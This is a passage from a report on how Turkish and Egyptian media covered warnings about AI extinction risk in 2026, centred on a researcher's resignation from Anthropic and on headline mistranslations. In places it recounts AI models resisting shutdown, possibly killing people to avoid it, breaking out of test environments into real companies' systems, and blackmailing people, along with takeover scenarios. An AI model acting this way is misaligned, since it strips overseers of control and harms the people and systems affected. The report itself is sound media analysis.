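In June 2026, the Turkish government launched its AI action plan for 2026 to 2030, *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* ("Türkiye AI Action Plan"), from the Ministry of Industry and Technology (Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı). In his foreword, President Erdoğan presented AI as a "lever" for development, security, production and welfare. He wrote that progress cannot be separated from morality and that AI should protect human dignity and privacy, but he named no specific danger.

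Kacır, still the minister, came closer to the scientists' warning in his own foreword, where he wrote that AI brings "structural risks" of a kind that humanity has never faced before. But the risks he went on to describe did not include human extinction. He wrote that countries that dominate data and critical infrastructure were widening the technological gap with the rest, then listed biased algorithms, breaches of privacy, cyberattacks, disinformation, disputes over intellectual property and changes in employment.

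Most of these are serious, but few are new to humanity. People had to deal with prejudice, propaganda and unequal access to technology long before computers. Losing control to a more capable machine would fit Kacır's description much better, and he may have had something like that in mind without wanting to alarm anyone. Or the phrase may only have been a formal way to introduce the familiar list. TMMOB had also used the term "structural risks" in April, perhaps by coincidence, since Kacır credited the commission's report as one of the plan's sources but not the union.

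The plan's summary may contain one more trace of Bletchley. Its fourth and last group of actions includes ensuring the *güvenlik* (safety or security) of AI models, and another passage calls for independent *güvenlik* assessments. If the ministry meant testing whether a powerful model might deceive people or escape their control, the plan would follow up the promise at Bletchley to develop testing tools. But the surrounding aims are sovereign AI capacity, foreign investment and diplomacy, so the ministry is at least as likely to have meant protecting Turkish models from hackers and foreign states. It also wanted regulation that would not slow innovation, and it introduced the plan by speaking of a "wide window of opportunity".

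### Egypt

Egypt issued a new national AI strategy in January 2025, but the searches found no statement by President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi or his communications ministers about loss of control, catastrophe or extinction. They could have missed one, particularly in a televised speech. A strong warning from the president would probably have been easy to find, though, because even before ChatGPT much of the Egyptian press's AI coverage was about the actions of the state.

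Silence from Egyptian ministers, even if complete, would be less significant than silence from Turkish ministers. Egypt had endorsed neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul warning, so its ministers had no earlier commitment to explain to the public.

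## September to December 2026: warnings from inside the AI companies

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. A senior colleague who remained at the company estimated the chance of this at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Turkish news outlets published the story online the same morning. The Egyptian examples begin a week later and include several opinion columns. Some local writers now joined the argument, and a columnist on a pro-government Turkish site explained the scientists' main worry. But the news reports still came almost entirely from foreign media.

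### The resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts on X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) says he announced his resignation on Monday, but *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (The New Indian Express, 2026), an AFP report, and the American news site Axios give Tuesday 8 September. Tuesday is almost certainly right, and it was already Wednesday in Istanbul and Cairo when he made the announcement.

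Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He called the risk from current models low, but said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

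Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also supported Coxon in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time current employees of the company publicly agreed.

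Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, and only Hubinger gave a probability. A careful report therefore had to attribute each date to the right person and the probability to Hubinger alone.

The number is a personal judgement. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, while the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99 per cent. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Their definitions of "doom" differ, and some include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control as well as extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, said that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

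Hubinger's estimate was not an outlier. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Nolan mentions no time limit for those answers, so Hubinger's ten-year figure is probably more alarming.

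### The same morning in Turkey

The state broadcaster's TRT Haber was among the first Turkish outlets to report the news, publishing *Yapay zeka araştırmacısı istifa etti* ("AI researcher resigned") at 10:22 on 9 September. Sabah's *Anthropic araştırmacısından şok istifa* (2026) ("Shock resignation by Anthropic researcher") followed at 10:35. An hour later, the popular news site Ensonhaber published Odoğlu's (2026) *Anthropic araştırmacısından yapay zeka açıklaması* ("AI statement from Anthropic researcher"). Samanyolu Haber's *Yapay zekanın gelişimi korkutuyor* (2026) ("The development of AI is frightening") credits the secular opposition paper Cumhuriyet as its source, so Cumhuriyet also had the story. Since both the state broadcaster and an opposition paper reported it, the story was not confined to one political camp.

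Their headlines differed a good deal in what they claimed and in whose name.

| Outlet | Claim in the headline | Apparent speaker | What happened to "could" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRT Haber, first report | "It will destroy humanity" | The researcher who resigned | Gone |
| Sabah | "AI could kill people!" | The researcher who resigned | Kept, but "all" is missing |
| Odoğlu | "They believe it could kill us all" | An Anthropic researcher, about others | Kept |
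| Samanyolu Haber | "It could destroy humanity within 10 years" | The researcher who resigned | Kept |
| TRT Haber, second report | The chance is "more than 10 per cent" | An Anthropic researcher | Replaced by a number |

Odoğlu's headline is the closest to what Coxon wrote, because it presents the danger as a belief held by the people who build AI. Sabah's used an exclamation mark and the word "shock", but its claim is by far the weakest because it mentions only killing people, whereas Hubinger had written about *all* humans.

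Coxon's phrase about gambling also became broader in translation. He had written "our lives", which Sabah translated as "people's lives" and Ensonhaber as "the future of humanity".

Samanyolu Haber's headline attributes a ten-year time limit to the man who resigned, but the limit is Hubinger's. The mistake is probably due partly to an ambiguity in Turkish. *On yıl* can mean "ten years" or "decade", so *on yılın sonuna kadar*, the phrase in the article's quotation from Coxon, can mean either "by the end of ten years" or "by the end of the decade". Sputnik Türkiye's *'Yapay zeka insanlığı yok edebilir' tartışması büyürken kıyamet senaryoları sıralandı* (2026) ("Doomsday scenarios listed as the 'AI could destroy humanity' debate grows") avoided the ambiguity by adding *bu* ("this").

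### "Will" and "could" at TRT Haber

The full headline of TRT Haber's first report was *Yapay zeka araştırmacısı istifa etti: İnsanlığı yok edecek*, "AI researcher resigned: It will destroy humanity". According to the summary below it, Anthropic's head of alignment science had revealed that many researchers at the company sincerely believed AI *could* destroy humanity.

In Turkish, "could" and "will" differ here by only two syllables. The verb in the summary is *yok edebileceğine*, in which *-ebil-* means "could" and *-eceğ-* is the future ending that Turkish normally needs in a reported clause of this kind. Without *-ebil-*, only the future meaning remains. A headline writer shortening the summary in a hurry could have changed "could" to "will" by accident. The headline still had "will" after the page was updated at 10:51.

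The change matters more here than it would have in 2023, because this time there was a number to compare the headline with. The headline presents extinction as certain, but a risk of "more than 10 per cent" is compatible with a nearly 90 per cent chance that humanity survives the decade.

The headline also leaves out the researchers whose belief the summary describes. It states what AI is going to do, and only a colon suggests that this is somebody's claim.

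The page also merges two people. Coxon resigned, while Hubinger, the head of alignment science, stayed. Anyone who read the headline and summary together would conclude that the head of alignment science had resigned. They would miss what was new about the real story, which is that a senior employee agreed with the warning and kept his job.

TRT Haber's follow-up, *Anthropic araştırmacısı* ("Anthropic researcher"), corrected most of these errors. It named Hubinger, gave both the figure of more than 10 per cent and the ten-year limit, and used "could" in its browser-tab title. The state broadcaster therefore published both the least accurate headline in the table and one of the most accurate, which haste explains better than any policy on AI would.

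### How it might happen, according to Anadolu and Sputnik

Anadolu Agency had published at least three stories on the affair by 10 September. One was about the reaction on social media and another was about Hubinger's estimate. The third was a long summary of what Coxon had told the American outlets Wired, CNN and Time. Its headline was *Anthropic'ten istifa eden Coxon'dan "yapay zeka uyum süreci ters giderse felakete yol açabilir" uyarısı* ("Warning from Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic: 'If the AI alignment process goes wrong it could lead to catastrophe'").

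Readers learned considerably more from the third story than from the agency's 2023 report on the extinction statement. It contained the argument for loss of control, from a badly controlled goal to resistance, in a few paragraphs of ordinary Turkish. Coxon explained that developers put a model through training environments and hope that it will behave reasonably at the end, but cannot fully control what it does. He compared the gap between a future AI and a human to that between a human and a monkey. He said a system that did not want people to switch it off might look for ways to stop them, and might consider killing them.

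Coxon also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to limit AI's ability to produce new systems on its own, and he thought cooperation between powers including the United States and China was essential. He said things might go well with some kind of agreement to slow down. The agency included Anthropic's reply that it had always been open about both the enormous benefits and the unprecedented risks, but quoted nobody who thought Coxon was wrong.

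Coxon had mentioned Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. According to Nolan, AI models under test had attacked the company's infrastructure. Anadolu could have confused readers by writing instead that "platforms such as Hugging Face" had done the hacking by themselves.

The other is the Turkish word for alignment, *uyum*, which also means harmony or adaptation. People use *uyum süreci* for a child's first weeks at school or a footballer's first months at a new club. A reader who did not know the technical sense could easily have taken the headline as a warning about how well society adjusts to AI, which is a real but much milder problem.

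Sputnik Türkiye, the Russian state outlet, took its scenarios from the New York Post. Stuart Russell described attacks on power grids, transport networks and financial markets. The investor Patri Friedman said that an AI could hire or blackmail people to do physical work for it. Max Tegmark, the organiser of the pause letter, worried about many biological weapons being used at once. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute worried about attacks on nuclear systems, and thought that billionaires would not be safe in their bunkers.

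The list explains how a computer program could hurt people, which is a common question, and Friedman's point about hired or deceived helpers is probably the most useful part. It explains less well why an AI would want to do any of this. It also mixes accidental loss of control with deliberate misuse, so a reader might think that better security at laboratories and power stations would deal with all of it. Everyone quoted works in the United States, and nobody disagrees. Sputnik filed the article under Life and did not blame American companies or the American government for the danger, although a Russian state outlet might have had reason to.

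By 20 September the Turkish coverage included a little more doubt. Haberler's *Bazı yapay zeka tahminleri insanlığın yok olma riskini %10'un üzerinde öne sürüyor* (2026) ("Some AI estimates put the risk of humanity's disappearance above 10%") called these estimates pessimistic and also reported other experts' view that the real risk was people using AI against other people. This fairly summarises a real disagreement, although an AI that people can use as a weapon may also be one that they cannot control. The headline is ambiguous, because "AI estimates" could also mean estimates made by AI.

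### Al-Shorouk in September

In Egypt, the private daily Al-Shorouk covered the subject repeatedly. On 15 September, under the words "More dangerous than nuclear", it asked whether AI would become an existential threat to humanity. The same day it ran a column by Khaled Ezz al-Arab titled "A Hiroshima moment.. but more dangerous". On 16 September it reported American senator Bernie Sanders's view that AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

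The coverage then moved from bombs to control of AI. On 17 September Al-Shorouk published a British researcher's views on whether AI was "really" escaping control, and in its technology column it asked whether humans had already lost control. The next day it turned to biological weapons and how the world was dealing with the existential risks of AI, bringing the total to six pieces in four days. On 29 September Al-Shorouk reported that AI researchers were warning about self-developing systems.

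The comparison with nuclear weapons had become much stronger since 2023, when even Daily Sabah's exaggerated headline on the extinction statement went only as far as "equal". Al-Shorouk's editors now used "more dangerous", though they used it in a question about a threat that might develop and attributed one version to Sanders, who said "may". Still, a reader who saw only the three headlines of 15 and 16 September would have seen AI ranked above nuclear weapons as a danger three times.

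Whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons depends on what one compares. Nuclear weapons have already killed many people, and thousands of them exist. But they do not act on their own or improve their own design, and a government that owns one knows roughly what it will do. People who call AI more dangerous usually mean that humans might lose control altogether, not that AI has done more harm so far. That makes "Hiroshima" an awkward comparison, because the bomb dropped there in 1945 worked as its makers intended.

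Many of these headlines are questions. An editor who asks whether humans have lost control puts the idea in readers' minds without making a claim that anyone could prove false. A question can also be an honest way to present a dispute, and the word "really" in the headline about the British researcher suggests some doubt.

The columns are the clearest change from 2023, when the two Egyptian columnists whose work survives told readers not to panic. On 26 September Mohamed Kamel Amr, a former foreign minister, published a column whose title mentioned both "fears of mass destruction" and "economic and political considerations". The technology column returned on 28 October with "The risks of AI". These titles show that Al-Shorouk thought the subject deserved space on its opinion pages, but not how many of its writers believed the warnings.

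### Youm7 and the year 2100

On 12 October, Youm7, the popular state-aligned paper, published the most alarming Egyptian headline of the autumn, "Study warns: AI threatens the annihilation of humanity before 2100". But according to Youm7's own summary, the study warned only that the misuse of AI may pose an existential risk.

The study came from a commission of the medical journal The Lancet on global threats to health, and Youm7 took its account from the Indian site India Today. The headline differs from the summary in four ways:

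- The danger comes from AI itself. In the summary it comes from people who misuse AI, for example to develop biological weapons.
- *Qad*, the particle for "may", has disappeared. The verb "threatens" still leaves some doubt, so the loss is smaller than at TRT Haber.
- "Existential risk" has become *fana'*, the word for annihilation with religious associations that did not turn up in reports on the 2023 warnings. The article itself also uses *inqirad*, the ordinary word for extinction.
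- The year 2100 appears beside the threat as if it were a deadline. In the article it belongs to the worst of several scenarios.

Youm7's editor changed the grammatical subject, which may mislead readers about what to do more than the TRT Haber editor's change of verb. A government can guard against malicious people by restricting dangerous biological materials and watching for attempts to make a weapon, but these measures seem irrelevant if the danger is AI.

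The article under the headline is quite careful. Youm7's writer, Moanes Hawas, reported in the second paragraph that the researchers considered the scenario unlikely but serious enough for governments to act early. He named nuclear war as the other threat that could end humanity by 2100, and added that the study covered 17 threats, including air pollution and child malnutrition. He also explained that nobody can calculate the odds well because there is no record of similar disasters to learn from.

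He included a figure that helps to judge the headline. Preventing the malicious use of AI could save 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100, or roughly 15 months for each of the world's more than eight billion people. Extinction would take decades of life per person, so the figure must describe either a much smaller disaster or the loss from extinction multiplied by a low probability. For comparison, the study estimated that preventing nuclear war could save 9.35 billion years of healthy life and about 133 million lives.

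In Turkey, Sabah's headline on the same findings kept "could" but, like Youm7's, left out the people who misuse AI. Both newspapers, which are pro-government, probably did this because "AI" is a shorter and more striking subject than "malicious use of AI".

A second Egyptian headline was less faithful to its article. On 14 October the newspaper Veto promised to reveal how the end of the world at the hands of AI could be "beneficial to humanity", but the arguments in the article did not go that far. They came from a piece by Kevin Hunt of Nottingham Trent University in The Conversation, a website for academics. Hunt compared AI to a parasite that spreads through society and changes it beyond human control, and argued that there was no decisive reason to expect the change to be for the worse. He also mentioned the faster-growing crops and relief from dangerous work that many supporters of AI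 expect from superintelligent machines.

Hunt described two kinds of extinction. In one, humanity disappears but leaves a successor, such as minds uploaded to the internet, and in the other it leaves nothing. Veto called them *al-inqirad al-niha'i* and *al-inqirad al-akhir*, which both mean roughly "final extinction", so readers can distinguish them only by the explanations. Hunt's optimism is also poorly justified, because not knowing that a change will be bad is a poor reason to accept an irreversible one.

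### Avşar's answer to Trump

Zakir Avşar, a professor who writes for the pro-government news site Haber7, made the most substantial local argument in these months. In *Yapay zekâ insanlığın sonunu mu getirecek?* ("Will AI bring the end of humanity?"), published on 21 September, Avşar (2026) begins with people who confide in AI or have it tell their fortunes, and then turns to Donald Trump. A week earlier, Trump had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Avşar wrote, as a pun, that Trump had found the debate about artificial intelligence "artificial".

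Avşar did not think this changed anything. For him, the question is now how far systems will remain compatible with human control as they become more capable and more independent, rather than whether people can build faster or more productive machines.

Avşar's first reason for taking the danger seriously was that the gravest warnings come largely from the scientists and company heads who led the development of the technology. He presented Amodei as calling for independent testing, international coordination and safety research that keeps pace with AI's abilities, rather than for a complete halt. He concluded that AI safety could not be left to the companies' internal checks.

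People who have seen the unreleased models are more credible witnesses, but company heads also have the most to gain from looking both powerful and responsible. Avşar cited Sam Altman's view that even a very small chance of catastrophe is unacceptable. Nolan reported that OpenAI had begun on 28 August to train a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Altman's words are hard to reconcile with his company's conduct, though fear of being overtaken by a rival could explain both.

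Avşar's second reason does not depend on trusting anyone. He argued that how people manage an unlikely but irreversible risk matters more than whether they believe a particular percentage. As in nuclear safety and biosecurity, he wrote, decisions should weigh the size of the harm and whether anyone could reverse it, as well as its probability. This is a better response to Hubinger's 10 per cent than arguing over whether the true figure is 5 or 20. Avşar was right to include probability, because a rule that ignored it would forbid almost any new technology.

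Avşar then explained alignment, giving the English word beside *uyum*, with a question he attributed to Yoshua Bengio: how can people make sure that an advanced system's goals reliably match their own? He wrote that an AI system does not have to hate people or want to hurt them, and that the trouble starts with a wrongly defined goal. Mücahid Köse had described a conscious, self-interested machine on Evrim Ağacı in 2024. Avşar avoided that image, which makes the argument easier to dismiss.

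The column's direct disagreement with the American president is also notable because a pro-government site published it. The writer sided with American companies and Canadian scientists, and even in this local argument he relied on foreign authorities (Amodei, Altman, Hinton and Bengio).

### A reassurance at the American embassy

A week later Alison Cossette, the founder of an American AI company, made the opposite case to Egyptian journalists at the United States embassy in Cairo. For Youm7's "Will AI wipe out humanity? An American expert answers" (2026), reporter Rabab Fathy asked her whether AI threatened humanity, given the many recent warnings, including some from a gathering in Washington earlier that month.

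Cossette replied that every powerful tool has risks, but that this is no reason to reject it. She said cars and aircraft would never have developed if their makers had stopped improving them. It reassured her that developers such as Altman and Amodei knew how powerful their technology was. She also approved of Anthropic publishing cases in which its models had broken into systems or done something unexpected. In her view, this showed that companies were pushing their models to the limit to see whether they were safe, and telling the public what they found.

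She is right about openness. Outsiders can judge these systems only if companies report the failures, and a company that hid them would be more worrying. But a company can know about a danger without being able to control it. Hubinger knew a great deal about the risk and said that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence. Some of the incidents were also more than successful tests, because the models had left their test environments and entered real companies' systems without anyone asking them to.

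The comparison with cars and aircraft has a similar weakness. Engineers made both safer by studying crashes, but the people who fear extinction from AI are worried about an accident that would leave nobody alive to study it.

Cossette had an interest in the industry's reputation, and embassies promote their countries' companies, but neither fact makes her wrong. A reporter at the event had asked about the end of humanity, but Youm7 also got a second article from her visit, on Egypt's chance to build a strong AI sector.

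### The hype charge in 2026

Coxon seems to have expected people to accuse him of exaggerating. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, and Samanyolu Haber, following Cumhuriyet, gave the denial its own subheading. The Turkish quotation, "not a marketing move or exaggeration", is slightly broader than the sentence AFP quoted. Some Turkish readers therefore saw his denial in the same article as the warning.

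Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell its shares to the public and, according to Nolan, was aiming for a listing as early as mid-October at a value that could approach two trillion dollars. The timing would have made it unusually easy for a columnist to argue that talk of a technology powerful enough to end humanity was free advertising. But Coxon had just left, and a company that wants investors does not normally benefit when its head of alignment science announces that it has no plan for its most important safety problem.

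None of the 2026 columns described here clearly makes the charge, but none of the searches was for that charge specifically, so columns that make it may well exist. Amr's "economic and political considerations" could equally mean companies that profit from fear or governments that ignore a danger because AI brings growth. Hunt wanted AI to serve people and the environment, not only the big technology companies, which is a complaint about who benefits rather than about false warnings.

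On 21 September, the opposition website Egypt Window ran a column by Salah Eddine Jourchi, a Tunisian analyst, titled "Artificial intelligence and human stupidity". Jourchi accused the AI companies of hiding the technology's deadly risks from the public. He recalled that Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, had called AI a danger to all humanity a year earlier, and that some people had thought he was exaggerating. Now, Jourchi wrote, specialists themselves were arguing about the danger. He cited Amodei's warning that groups of AI agents might take control of parts of the internet within about a year if development continued without enough controls.

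His evidence does not fit that conclusion well, since Amodei had given the warning in public. But the accusation shows that readers who think the companies lie for profit may decide that the danger is either smaller or larger than the companies say.

### October and November

The Associated Press reported that on 9 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what the company called a "breach of trust", an account the researchers dispute. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

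The searches for this report did not cover either event, so it is unknown whether Turkish or Egyptian media reported them. Anadolu probably reported at least one, since it published three stories on one resignation in two days. Turkish interest continued after September, with Anadolu and Habertürk both covering Hinton's regrets in early November.

### Compared with spring 2023

Five reports from Turkish outlets survive from spring 2023, all in English, and none survive from Egypt. About eleven reports in Turkish survive from 9 and 10 September 2026, counting earlier stories that Anadolu and Sputnik link to, and more than a dozen Egyptian pieces survive from between 15 September and 28 October. Coverage very probably grew, but these figures cannot show by how much, because recent pages are easier to find than three-year-old ones and most of the 2026 examples came from searches in Turkish and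 Arabic. The eleven or so Turkish reports are also not all independent, since they drew on Forbes, the New York Post, Wired and one another.

The later start of coverage in Egypt is weak evidence that newsrooms there were slower, because only one Arabic search was for reports of the resignation itself, and it returned only pages in English.

Daily Sabah took two days to report the extinction statement in 2023, while its sister paper Sabah reported Coxon's resignation within hours. Part of the difference in speed may be because Daily Sabah publishes in English and Sabah in Turkish.

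The coverage explained more than before but was no more critical. Anadolu's 2023 report moved from the extinction statement to a bill about nuclear launches, while its 2026 report described how a machine might resist its makers. Daily Sabah's long agency story of June 2023 included the complaint that dire warnings hype AI makers' products, but Anadolu's story on Coxon and Sputnik's list of scenarios include no sceptical views.

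Local voices increased mainly on the opinion pages. Avşar argued with Trump, Al-Shorouk published several columnists, and an Egyptian reporter asked an American guest about human survival. But Anadolu and Sputnik still quoted no AI researcher from Turkey, and Youm7's report on the Lancet study quoted none from Egypt. Turkey was even hosting an AI trade fair, GITEX AI Türkiye, when the story broke. Anadolu covered the fair's second day on 10 September, the same day it summarised what Coxon had told three American news organisations.
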